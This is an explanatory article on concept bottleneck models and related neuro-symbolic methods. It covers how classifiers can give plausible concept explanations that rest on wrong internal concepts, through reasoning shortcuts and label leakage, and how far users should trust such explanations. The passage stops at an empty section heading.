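# Plausible concept explanations backed by wrong internal concepts, and how far users should trust them

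## What a concept explanation is and what it means to trust one

A concept explanation accounts for an AI system's output by listing the named properties that supposedly led to it, such as "striped chest" for a bird or "irregular border" for a mole. Most work on such explanations concerns image classifiers, neural networks that turn pixels into an answer through a long series of numbers with no obvious meaning to the user. Medicine is a common setting. Dermatologists already assess skin lesions with checklists of named signs, so a system that reports the same signs appears to work as they do. Whether it does depends on how well each name matches the quantity the system computes for it.

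A degenerate concept is an internal quantity that carries a concept's name without tracking what the name means. In an invented example, a classifier labels a photograph of a mole "melanoma", and a biopsy confirms the diagnosis. The classifier's explanation gives "irregular border" a high score, and the border is indeed ragged. But the score is high because a ruler lies beside the mole. In the training photographs, doctors had mostly placed rulers next to lesions that already worried them, so rulers, ragged borders and melanomas appeared together, and detecting rulers worked almost as well as detecting ragged borders. The next patient may have a smooth, harmless mole with a ruler beside it and get the same explanation.

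The elements of this case appear in published work. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) prints an explanation for a correct melanoma diagnosis that lists irregular dark blotches with asymmetric borders first. *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) includes rulers, dark image corners and hairs among the features that confound skin-lesion classifiers. It cites an experiment by Bissoto and colleagues in which a classifier still reached an AUC of 73%, where guessing gives 50%, with the lesions completely covered. Earlier work cited in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that surgical skin markings cut one certified network's specificity, the share of harmless lesions it cleared, from 84.1% to 45.8%.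 Those findings concern diagnoses, but *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar problem with a named concept in a model trained on birds. When Margeloiu and colleagues examined the model's score for "leg color" with several heat-map methods, none of the maps highlighted the leg.

### The concept bottleneck model

The model with the "leg color" score was a concept bottleneck model (CBM), a design in which concepts are a fixed stage of the computation. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) named this older idea and studied it systematically. In a CBM, the concept encoder g turns the input x, say a photograph, into a short list of concept scores, c = g(x). The label predictor f then turns those scores into the answer, y = f(c). Since f receives only the scores, all information about the photograph has to pass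 through them, hence "bottleneck". To build a CBM, Koh and colleagues took an ordinary network, resized one layer to have one unit per concept, and added a training penalty that pulls each unit towards its annotated concept. They tried this on knee X-rays, using 10 clinical signs to predict an arthritis grade, and on bird photographs, using 112 attributes to predict which of 200 species was shown.

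Both parts need training, and the order matters. Write c\* and y\* for the concepts and label that human annotators supplied.

- Independent training fits g to predict c\* from x and, separately, fits f to predict y\* from c\*. Only in use does f receive the encoder's imperfect scores.
- Sequential training fits g first, then fits f to the scores that g actually produces.
- Joint training fits both at once, by minimising the sum, over all training examples, of L(f(g(x)), y\*) + λ Σⱼ Lⱼ(gⱼ(x), cⱼ\*).

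In the joint formula, the first term penalises wrong labels, the second penalises each wrong concept separately, and λ sets how much concept errors count relative to label errors. As λ approaches zero, training no longer ties the units to their named concepts and the model becomes an ordinary network, while a very large λ gives a result close to sequential training.

| Training | What f learns from | Error on knee grade (RMSE, scale 0–3) | Wrong bird species |
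|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | annotated concepts | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | scores from a finished encoder | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | scores from an encoder still in training | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the knee data, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. On the bird data, it did, but joint training recovered much of the loss with λ at only 0.01. Joint training also means that optimizing for correct labels can change the concept scores and encourage leakage, in which the scores carry label information beyond what their names convey. Average concept error on the birds was about 3% in all three training modes, so no one would notice the difference from that figure alone.

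An intervention is a user's change to a concept value, after which the model recomputes its prediction. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sparrow whose striped chest the encoder fails to detect, so the predictor returns the wrong species. The user sees the stripes and clicks the box for "striped chest". The software then changes the score to +1, the value for "present", and runs f again, which returns the right species. In simulations on the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues found that replacing just two of the ten scores with a radiologist's values cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But when they trained a joint model with too small a λ, supplying the annotated values made its predictions slightly worse, because the predictor had adapted to scores that no longer meant what their names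 implied.

Intervening on a concept score tests f, which maps the scores to a diagnosis, but not g, which computes the scores from the image. In the ruler case, a sceptical doctor could switch "irregular border" off and watch the probability of melanoma fall. The same would happen in a model that detects irregular borders correctly. The experiment therefore confirms that the diagnosis depends on the score labelled "irregular border", but doesn't show what drives that score.

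Still, the designers had good reasons for optimism. Koh and colleagues began with the example of a radiologist who wants to find out whether a model classified the joint space as too narrow, and whether a bone spur would change the model's grade. Unlike an ordinary network, a CBM lets the radiologist pose such questions. Others hoped CBMs would be easier to debug. In an example from *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024), an engineer traces a wrong prediction of "apple" to a wrong prediction of the concept "Red Fruit". There was also some evidence that CBMs are less easily misled by irrelevant cues. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new scenes so that each species had its own type of background in training, then shuffled the pairings for the test. The ordinary network got the species wrong 62.7% of the time and the CBMs 48 to 50%, plausibly because several species share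 each concept, so no concept is tied to a single background.

They did not expect this of an arbitrary set of concepts, and they also said that interventions depend on the predicted concepts aligning with the true ones. They estimated this alignment by measuring concept accuracy on held-out data, but acknowledged in a footnote that a model with spurious correlations can still score high on a skewed validation set. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) gives the same warning about concepts that themselves contain shortcut information, such as the ruler.

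### Concepts found in a finished model

The main alternative leaves the classifier as it is and looks for concepts afterwards. In the best-known version, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), an analyst collects images that show a concept and images that do not, then feeds them to the finished network. Yan and colleagues report that 20 to 70 examples per concept are enough. The analyst fits a linear classifier that separates the two groups by the network's internal activations, and the direction that separates them represents the concept. The analyst then measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small step in that direction. Newer tools start from the network's individual units instead. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) presents one that lets a user type a description and retrieve the units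 whose most strongly activating images match it.

These methods need no concept labels during training and apply to models already in use, but a direction found after training may measure "irregular border" well and still play no part in the diagnosis. A CBM avoids this uncertainty because it computes the diagnosis only from its concept scores, which leaves open only what each score measures. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, demonstrated the problem with a skin-cancer network whose training images had never contained a certain microscope artefact. When the artefact was correlated with melanoma in the audit images, linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a concept off the activations, still assigned it up to 12% of the total importance. The concepts may also be hard to find. When Koh and colleagues probed an ordinary bird classifier for the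 112 attributes, they got about 9% of them wrong, compared with 3% for a CBM's scores.

### Plausibility, faithfulness and factual correctness

People who call an explanation good may mean different things. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues distinguish three of them in *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study in which doctors and medical students read chest X-rays with AI advice. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a person. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model computed. Factual correctness is whether its content is true of the case, regardless of what the model computed. An explanation can do well on any two of these and badly on the third.

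In the ruler case, only faithfulness fails, because the border is ragged and a ragged border is a good reason to suspect melanoma. Factual correctness fails in a hypothetical example from Koh and colleagues, in which a radiologist realises that a reported bone spur is an artefact in the image. If the score normally tracks spurs but was wrong this time, the explanation is faithful and plausible but false. Cases where only plausibility fails are odder. One bird explanation reproduced in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* lists "NOT large black spider" among the reasons for identifying a great grey shrike. If the score does track spiders and the photograph contains none, that item is true and faithful, but few birdwatchers would find it persuasive.

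One could object to the first of these verdicts that a CBM's explanations are faithful by construction, because it computes its label from the listed scores and nothing else. That is true of the scores, but users read the concept names too, and "irregular border: 0.9" misdescribes the computation if the 0.9 came from detecting a ruler in the image.

All three qualities are also separate from whether the advice is correct. For one X-ray in Kayser and colleagues' study, the system wrongly suggested bleeding into the lung's air sacs, but expert radiologists rated its explanation as largely correct. For another, it correctly identified aspiration, but they rated its explanation poorly.

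Users can judge some of these qualities more easily than others. Plausibility is their own reaction, so they always notice it. They can check factual correctness when the concept is visible and they know what it looks like. Most people can see whether a sparnow's chest has stripes if the photo shows the chest, but Kayser and colleagues needed three experienced radiologists for the chest X-rays. People can disagree about some concepts even when they check carefully. When two members of Bogani and colleagues' team independently marked the concepts in their test items, they agreed on 90% of the judgements about birds but only 74% of those about emails, where the concepts included things like "operational tone".

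Users can hardly tell from the screen whether an explanation is faithful. The doctor in the ruler case sees exactly what she would see with a sound border detector, and checking the border only reassures her. To find the fault, she would need photographs that show a ruler or a ragged border without the other, and some reason to look for them. Experimenters can create such conditions. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes a test in which Raman and colleagues masked the part of an image that contains a concept and found that CBMs still output certain values for it. Adding a heat map to the interface helps less. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) warns that a map for one concept, viewed alone, may convince a user that the model used the right part of the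 bird, when the same part also drives its other concept scores. Heat maps can also raise false alarms. The heat-map method in *CAMEO* (2026), a study of skin-condition diagnosis, consistently highlights a ruler in the corner because the method responds strongly to sharp edges.

### Trust and reliance

In research on people who work with AI, trust is the expectation that a system will help in an uncertain situation. It is an attitude, and researchers mostly measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is the observable behaviour of following the system's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that the two can diverge, since a person may have to use a system she distrusts, or may report high trust in one merely because it tends to agree with her. Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice.

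The overall acceptance rate does not measure either error. Suppose a system is right in eight of ten yes-or-no cases, the mix that Bogani and colleagues gave their participants. A user who accepts every answer gets eight right. Another user, who rejects both wrong answers and mistakenly rejects one right answer, gets nine. The first user shows pure deference, a general tendency to follow advice whether it is right or wrong. The second shows discrimination, the ability to follow correct advice and reject wrong advice, which is what Raees and Papangelis mean by appropriate reliance. An explanation that merely sounds good can increase deference, which raises users' scores if the system is more accurate than they are. That improvement comes from the system's accuracy, and the same deference would lower their scores on a set of cases that the system handles badly.

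### Confidence in a single concept

Trust is calibrated when it matches actual performance. For a CBM, confidence in the label should match how often the label is right, and confidence in a concept such as "striped chest" should match how often that concept is right, which may be a very different number. *ReCAP* (2026), a study of systems that acquire concepts one at a time to reach a diagnosis, concludes that a correct diagnosis does not imply a reliable explanation. Trust questionnaires easily conflate the two kinds of confidence. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that theirs did not distinguish trust in the concept detection from trust in the final label.

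Their own email classifier sorted legitimate from fraudulent messages with 92.3% accuracy but missed most instances of one of its six concepts, whether an email urges the recipient to open an attachment. Of 1,000 test emails, 67 did so, and the encoder flagged about five of them. It did much better on a concept that combined fear and authority, finding 91% of 501 instances. A user who assumed the classifier's overall accuracy applied to every concept would greatly overestimate how well it detects requests to open attachments.

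Overall accuracy can be misleading when a concept is rare. The encoder's verdict on attachment requests matched the annotation in roughly 94% of the emails, but because such requests are rare, always answering "absent" would have scored about the same. When the encoder reports an attachment request, it is right about 71% of the time, but it misses almost all of the emails that contain one. Calibrated trust would therefore depend on both the concept and whether the encoder reports it as present or absent.

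Judging whether a concept is "right" also requires a standard, which is sometimes only approximate. Language models produced the email annotations using experts' labels for a subset of the emails. The standard bird annotations are assigned by species, so a bird seen from behind can still be labeled as having a striped chest. In *SketchXplain* (2026), a melanoma model's training labels for border irregularity came from an image-processing rule based on the length of the lesion's perimeter.

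Even with perfect annotations, another gap would remain, because a score can agree with experts while measuring something else. Suppose that in the clinic with the ruler habit, the "irregular border" score agrees with expert judgement in 90% of cases. A doctor there who gives it 90% confidence is well calibrated, although the score measures rulers. If she moves to a hospital where nurses lay a ruler beside every mole, the score will still be labelled "irregular border", but it will be high for smooth and ragged borders alike, and 90% confidence will be far too much.

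## How a model reaches right answers with wrong concepts

In the ruler case, the training photographs were at fault, but a model can also learn wrong concepts from flawless data. If the rule that connects concepts to labels gives several combinations of concepts the same label, the labels alone don't determine which combination an image contains, no matter how many images there are.

Researchers have studied this problem mostly in neuro-symbolic predictors, which combine a neural network with explicit logical rules. These have the same two stages as a CBM, but people write the second stage as a rule instead of fitting it to data. They usually train the predictor with only labels, because concept annotations are expensive. Even a correct rule can leave the concepts with unintended meanings, contrary to what many expected. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari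 and colleagues (2023) worked out when this happens and how many wrong solutions a given rule allows.

### The definition of a reasoning shortcut

Let x be an input, y its correct label and K the rule. The network assigns a probability p(c | x) to every combination of concepts c. If the rule gives each combination exactly one label, the probability of the correct label is

p(y | x; K) = Σ p(c | x), summed over all combinations c for which K gives y.

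Training maximises the average logarithm of this probability over the training set D, written L(p, D, K). A reasoning shortcut is a concept distribution p(C | X) that satisfies two conditions:

- L(p, D, K) is maximal, so no other setting of the network fits the training labels better.
- p(C | X) differs from p\*(G | X), the distribution of the true concepts G.

The first condition excludes models that merely need more training. It also explains why label accuracy cannot reveal a shortcut. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) points out that the sum stays the same however the network divides probability among the combinations that lead to y. If all the probability moves from the true combination to a false one with the same label, neither the training loss nor the accuracy on new images of the same kind changes.

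### Counting the solutions of a driving rule

The standard illustration is a self-driving car that must stop if the light is red or a pedestrian is present. These two concepts produce four possible situations. The car goes when neither is present and stops when there is a red light, a pedestrian, or both.

Suppose the network always reports a given situation in the same way. It is then a map from the four true situations to four reported ones, and there are 4⁴ = 256 such maps. A map that gets every label right must report the clear road as clear, since only that report yields "go". It can report each of the three stop situations as any of the three, since they all yield "stop". That leaves 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps, of which one is the intended map and the other 26 are reasoning shortcuts. More generally, if n combinations of concepts lead to a label, that label multiplies the number of maps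 by nⁿ.

The calculation assumes that every image determines its concepts, that the training data cover all four situations, and that the network is flexible enough to represent any map. It shows that more images of the same four situations would not help, but it does not give the odds of a bad outcome, because training may favour some maps over others.

Concept labels reduce the number of possible maps. If annotators label both concepts in images that show only a red light, the network has to get that situation right, which leaves 3 × 3 = 9 maps. Annotating two of the stop situations leaves 3, and annotating all three leaves only the intended map. Engineers can also rule out every unintended map without annotations if they compute the red-light score only from the part of the image with the traffic light, and the pedestrian score only from the part with the road. Each score must then be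 off when its object is absent, or the clear road would get the wrong label. A red light alone must turn on the red-light score, because the pedestrian score cannot respond to it, and a pedestrian alone must turn on the pedestrian score for the same reason.

One of the 26 shortcuts swaps the two concepts, which never causes a wrong action in ordinary traffic. Marconato and colleagues consider reusing such concepts in an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians.

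| True situation | Swapped model reports | Ordinary rule: correct / swapped | Emergency rule: correct / swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | clear road | go / go | go / go |
| Red light alone | pedestrian alone | stop / stop | go / stop |
| Pedestrian alone | red light alone | stop / stop | stop / **go** |
| Both | both | stop / stop | stop / stop |

The network is unchanged and the new rule is correct, yet the ambulance waits at an empty crossing and drives on when someone is in the road. Formal verification would not catch the error. If the car's pedestrian concept responds to traffic lights, a proof that the car always stops when that concept is active does not show that it stops for pedestrians.

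The explanations were wrong even before the rule changed, since the car gave "red light" as its reason for stopping in front of a pedestrian. A passenger could notice this mistake by looking at the road, but the doctor in the ruler case had no such clue because the border was in fact ragged. A swap like the car's produces false concept values in everyday cases, so even a modest set of images with concept annotations would reveal it, but developers who have only labels can't make that check.

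Finding out what the network has learned and renaming its concepts repairs the swap, but none of the other 25 shortcuts. Many of them merge situations, for example by reporting every stop situation as a red light alone, and no new name can recover the lost distinction. Not every application needs that distinction, however. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a survey of this research, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) stress that a predictor with shortcuts can be as accurate as one without them and still obey its rule. The harm comes when people read the concepts as explanations or use them for another task.

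### Digits that collapse, and rules that the model learns

Merging can go much further than in the driving example. In a benchmark task called MNIST-SumParity, a model receives images of two handwritten digits and predicts whether their sum is odd. The concepts are the values of the digits. A model that uses only two of the ten values, outputting 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit, gets every label right, even if the training data contain all 100 pairs. Its explanation for a 7 and a 4 would be "1 + 0 is odd".

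In that example, the rule is fixed and correct. A CBM also learns its label predictor, which allows more kinds of error. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to this case in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. Without concept labels, a model's concepts have no names, so some differences from the true concepts are harmless. For example, a model might use its value 3 for every handwritten 7, and a learned rule that treats 3 as 7 would compensate. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore accept any model whose concepts match the true ones after reordering and one-to-one renaming of values, provided its rule reverses those changes exactly. A joint reasoning shortcut is a model that fits the labels as well as possible but fails this test. For MNIST-SumParity with digits from 0 to 4, the paper reports 64 shortcuts when the rule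 is fixed and about 100,000 when the model learns it.

In one version of their task, the training data never includes an even digit followed by an odd one. A model could then reduce each digit to its parity and subtract the second from the first. This correctly gives 0 for two even or two odd digits and 1 for an odd digit followed by an even one. For an even digit followed by an odd one, it gives −1, which is not a valid answer.

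Bortolotti and colleagues trained CBMs on this data and measured them by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. Without any concept labels, the models scored 0.99 on familiar kinds of pairs and 0.01 on the missing kind. Labelling every digit raised the score on the missing kind only to 0.40. Training the label predictor on the correct digits, without labelling the digits in the images, left it at 0.01. Doing both raised it to 0.97. Koh and colleagues relied on full concept annotation in the original CBMs, but in this test it did not ensure that the learned rule would work on new combinations. If two concepts always occur together in training, the predictor can use either one, even when the scores for both concepts are accurate.

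### When the correct concepts can be recovered

The same theory gives conditions under which training on labels recovers the right concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues assume that each image determines its concepts and the concepts determine the label. They prove that if there are no deterministic joint shortcuts, every model with maximal label likelihood has the intended concepts and rule, up to the harmless renaming. An equivalent theorem holds when the rule is fixed, and in that case the model recovers the concepts exactly.

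The proof needs one more condition because a network can also split its probability between combinations, for instance by giving 50% to each of two. The condition is that splitting probability between combinations with different labels never makes the label predictor more confident than it would be for one of them alone. When this holds, eliminating all the deterministic shortcuts also eliminates those that split probability. It holds for most of the architectures tested.

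It is hard to check whether the count is zero because the number of possible maps grows rapidly with the number of concepts. Two yes-or-no concepts allow 256 maps, and three allow 8⁸, or nearly 17 million. A program called countrss therefore translates the question into a logical formula and estimates how many solutions the formula has. Developers can run it before training a model if they can state the rule and the combinations of concepts that the training data will contain.

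For models that apply one shared network to each part of the input, Wang and colleagues (2023) found a simpler test, which Marconato and colleagues explain in their survey. A task passes if inputs with the same concept in every position get a different label for each concept. Adding two digits passes because 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on have different sums, but predicting only whether the sum is odd or even fails because all those sums are even.

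If a task passes the test, low label error implies low concept error, but the guarantee is loose. Suppose a network misreads one in ten 3s as 5s. It will misread both digits in only about one in a hundred pairs of 3s, and the test guarantees a wrong label only for those pairs. With two digits, the bound on concept error therefore scales with the square root of the label error, so a label error of 1% is compatible with a concept error of around 10%, up to a constant factor.

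### Label scores and concept scores in practice

The theory shows that shortcuts can occur, but experiments are needed to tell whether ordinary training leads to them. Bortolotti and colleagues compared label and concept scores on three tasks of the kind collected in rsbench, a benchmark suite for reasoning shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues had earlier used BDD-OIA, a set of real driving scenes with 21 concepts and four possible actions. In the table below, the models with a given rule are all versions of DeepProbLog, which combines a network's concept probabilities with logical rules. The models with a learned rule are CBMs trained without concept labels. Their concept scores are based on the best available matching of learned concepts to true ones.

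| Task | Rule | Concept labels | Label F1 (%) | Concept F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | given | no | 98 | 99 |
| Sum of two digits | learned | no | 98 | 99 |
| Parity of the sum | given | no | 99 | 43 |
| Parity of the sum | learned | no | 90 | 9 |
| Clevr (rendered objects) | given | no | 99 | 25 |
| Clevr (rendered objects) | learned | no | 99 | 19 |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | given | no | 71.4 | 39.4 |
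| BDD-OIA (driving) | given | yes | 68.2 | 60.5 |

The addition task serves as a control. It has no shortcuts when the model processes each digit separately, and both kinds of model learned the digits almost perfectly on it. Their poor concept scores on parity, which uses the same handwritten digits, therefore cannot be due to illegible images. They scored poorly because the parity label does not contain enough information to tell the digits apart.

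The driving result is harder to interpret. The label score was only 71.4%, so the formal definition applies only loosely. Some concepts may also be hard to detect, since even a concept extractor trained entirely on concept labels reached only 60.3%. The relevant comparison is therefore between roughly 39% and 60%, which is still a large loss. For some actions, the model without concept labels had merged all the true combinations into a single reported one. For left turns, this happened even with concept labels, because annotators had marked the necessary concepts as absent in many images.

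Concept labels raised the driving model's concept score by 21 points but lowered its action score by about three, so a developer who chose between models by action score alone would discard the one with the better explanations.

### Remedies and their limits

Concept labels are the most direct remedy, but guaranteeing that a model learns the right concepts may require labels for every combination of them. Twenty-one yes-or-no concepts have more than two million combinations (2²¹), although traffic rules exclude many of them. With fewer annotations, a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still get the others wrong. Marconato and colleagues tested partial remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd, a task in which a model learns to add digits from only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. Without any remedy, three neuro-symbolic methods had label scores between 85% and 99% but concept scores below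 1%. Adding some concept labels raised one method's concept score only to 21.5% and did not improve the other two. When the researchers also added a penalty that encourages the network to use all the concept values, the first method's score rose only to 41.5%, while the other two reached 88.0% and 98.6%.

Training on several tasks at once removes every map that fails on any of them. If the car has to learn the ordinary rule and the ambulance rule together, a red light alone is the only situation labeled both "stop" and "go in an emergency", so the network has to identify it. A pedestrian alone and a pedestrian at a red light still have the same pair of labels, which leaves 2 × 2 = 4 maps instead of 27, and the swap is no longer one of them. In an experiment with a few digit pairs, concept scores were zero after training on sums alone, 38% to 78% after training on products alone, and at least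 98% after training on both.

The choice of tasks matters, however. The survey by Marconato and colleagues describes a training set with two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A model can get both right while reading 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1. Adding a second task that asks which digit in each sum is larger doesn't rule out these false readings, because they give the right answers there too.

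Reconstruction requires no extra labels. A second network tries to rebuild the image from the concepts and from separate variables for style, such as handwriting. It fails if the concepts treat two different situations as the same. In the driving example, this reduces the 27 maps to 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. Reconstruction doesn't rule out the swap, because the network can rebuild an image just as well from concepts with exchanged names. On MNIST-EvenOdd, reconstruction alone left all three methods with concept scores of 0.1% or less. It is also hard to apply to street scenes, where the second network would have to separate a pedestrian from the background before redrawing them.

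Architectural separation, the approach that computed each driving concept from its own part of the image, works very well on some tasks. Marconato and colleagues trained networks on exhaustive data until they had 30 for each method that predicted the labels almost perfectly. On a puzzle about the parity of three bits, all of them had learned a shortcut, and on digit addition between 83% and 100% had. When the same network processed each bit or digit separately, none did. But the models that failed on MNIST-EvenOdd and on the parity of sums also processed digits separately. Separation keeps a network from mixing up two objects, but the network can still treat a 7 and a 1 as the same digit. In real scenes, a system also has to locate the objects first, and errors in locating them carry over to the concepts.

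A more recent approach, by Galván-López and colleagues, uses one labelled image for each concept value, such as a single handwritten 7, together with slightly altered copies. The network converts these images into vectors, whose average is the prototype for 7. The closer a new image lies to a prototype, the more probability the model gives that value. When two digits are labelled with their sum, 10, the method takes pairs that the addition rule allows, such as 1 + 9 and 2 + 8, from a prepared list. It then weights each pair by how well it matches the prototypes and trains the network towards the weighted average.

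In one test, the model had to decide whether small Sudoku boards filled with handwritten digits were valid. An earlier method that searched the possible solutions without examples judged 76% of the boards correctly but recognised only 32% of the digits, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four. With one example per digit, the new method recognised 99% of the digits and judged 90% of the boards correctly. On MNIST-EvenOdd, digit accuracy rose from 27% to 96%, even though training included no pairs of the kind tested. The examples account for only part of the improvement. Digit accuracy on the Sudoku boards fell to 90% without the prototypes, and to 73% when the method considered only one possible solution at a time.

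Digits and simple shapes suit prototypes well because images of the same value look alike. The theoretical guarantee for prototypes, from earlier work by Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), assumes that the concepts form separate clusters in the network's internal representation. Galván-López and colleagues leave BDD-OIA to future work, and the survey by Marconato and colleagues lists both prototypes and ordinary concept labels among the remedies that failed to remove all shortcuts on BDD-OIA. Medical concepts are also difficult because a photograph of an irregular border also shows skin, hair and perhaps a ruler. If the example includes a ruler, the prototype may represent the ruler as much as the border, and correct diagnoses from a clinic that habitually uses rulers in its photographs would not help separate the two.

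## How concept scores carry information their names do not mention

A reasoning shortcut gives a concept the wrong meaning, but a score that always identifies its concept correctly can still carry extra information, because the concept is either present or absent while the score is a number. A user sees "fur: present" whether the score is 0.6 or 0.9, but the label predictor receives the number and can learn to treat the two values differently.

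Suppose a classifier has to tell cats from dogs using only the concept "fur" (a variant of an example in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022). Every animal in the photographs has fur and half of them are cats, so knowing that an animal has fur doesn't help, and guessing gives 50% accuracy. But if the encoder gives cats a fur score of 0.6 and dogs 0.9, the label predictor can use a threshold of 0.75 to classify every animal correctly. Both scores mean "present", so the concept prediction is also correct every time. Yet "dog, because it has fur" doesn't explain the classification, since the cats have fur too.

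Leakage is the label information in the concept scores that the true concepts do not contain. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, express it as conditional mutual information. With c for the scores, c\* for the true concepts and y\* for the true label, it is

I(y\*; c | c\*) = H(y\* | c\*) − H(y\* | c, c\*).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the label when the true concepts are known, and the second is the uncertainty when the scores are known too. For the cats and dogs, the first term is 1 bit, as for a coin toss, and the second is 0, so the leakage is 1 bit. If the encoder gave every animal 0.9, both terms would be 1 bit and the leakage would be 0.

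### Why training produces leakage

Under joint training, leakage can lower the total loss. Suppose the encoder that gives every animal 0.9 instead gives cats 0.6. With the usual logarithmic loss, this raises the average concept loss by about 0.2, which joint training multiplies by λ. It also lets the label loss fall from 0.69, the value for a coin toss, to almost zero. At λ = 0.01, the setting Koh and colleagues used for birds, the weighted concept loss rises by only about 0.002. The total loss would fall even at λ = 1.

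Margeloiu and colleagues tested for this effect in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* by training knee X-ray models with one concept each. They compared each model with an "oracle" that predicted the arthritis grade from the true value of the same concept. A model that passed on only the concept should do about as well as the oracle. The oracles' errors ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, while the jointly trained models' errors ranged from 0.44 to 0.50, not far above the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. The single-concept model with the lowest error used a concept that was among the least useful to the oracles.

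Concept scores can leak information about the labels even when the encoder is trained without them, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Sequential training had given errors much closer to the oracle's, which seemed to confirm that joint training was the cause of the leakage. Their model classified handwritten digits as odd or even using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all 4s and 5s from the data, so the true answer to both was always no, and a predictor given only the true concepts would be right half the time. They trained the encoder first, without the labels, and then fitted the label predictor to its scores. The predictor was right 69% of the time.

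This happens because a score reflects both which side of the encoder's boundary an image is on and how far it is from that boundary. All the digits were on the "no" side, but their distances from the boundary varied with their position along the main direction in which the images differed. That direction alone was enough to predict odd or even with 86% accuracy. So a soft score, which can take any value between yes and no, always contains some information about the image besides the concept, and a flexible label predictor will use whatever helps.

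How much extra information the scores carry depends partly on design choices unrelated to the concepts. In an artificial task, Mahinpei and colleagues reached 74.5% accuracy using the true concepts and 95.9% using a model's unrestricted scores. Restricting the scores to between 0 and 1 reduced the accuracy from 95.9% to 89.5%. The higher accuracy with unrestricted scores therefore does not prove that the concepts are relevant to the task.

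The problem is worse when the list of concepts is incomplete, because the label then depends on something that has no score. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, in which the label was "yes" if at least two were true, and gave a jointly trained model only two of the concepts. Those two determine the label when they agree, which is half the time, and guessing otherwise gives an overall accuracy of 75%, but the model exceeded 90%. Each of its two scores carried information about the missing concept, predicting it with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing. Adding an unnamed unit did not help, because it did not consistently learn the missing concept.

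Correlated concepts cause a different problem. In an example from Havasi and colleagues, fur and scales exclude each other, but an encoder that scores every concept separately cannot express "one or the other", so it may give an unclear photograph a middling score for both. A label predictor can learn what that pattern means only if it receives the raw scores rather than yes-or-no values. Forcing the scores to be uncorrelated does not solve the problem, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. Mahinpei and colleagues applied concept whitening, a method that removes these correlations, and could still predict each of three digit concepts from the part of the network assigned to any other.

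### Rounding the scores

One remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the label predictor. Rounding turns both 0.6 and 0.9 into 1, so the scores no longer distinguish the cats from the dogs, as intended. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on data sets whose concepts were designed to carry no information about the label. Unrounded scores gave high accuracy, and rounding reduced it to about 50%. Rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty about whether a concept is present. The same paper recovers some of that uncertainty by running the encoder many times with random parts switched off, then averaging the predictions made from the rounded scores.

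Rounded scores can still leak information about the class through their errors. If the encoder wrongly reports "no fur" for one cat in five and never for a dog, then "no fur" identifies the animal as a cat. The leakage is about 0.11 bits instead of 1.

Mahinpei and colleagues found a further reason for caution when they replaced meaningful concepts with random ones. Each random concept was defined by an arbitrary plane through the space of all possible images, and was "true" for images on one side of the plane. They again asked whether a digit was even.

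| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no values | Accuracy from soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Havasi and colleagues say that yes-or-no concepts prevent leakage, but Mahinpei and colleagues warn that it may occur with any kind of score. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. The 78.3% comes from information in the concepts themselves, so it is not leakage under the formula above. The result is still a problem for someone reading an explanation, because a long enough list of yes-or-no properties can predict a label well even if none of them means anything. Good predictions therefore do not show that the named properties are the ones that matter.

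### When a correct intervention spoils the answer

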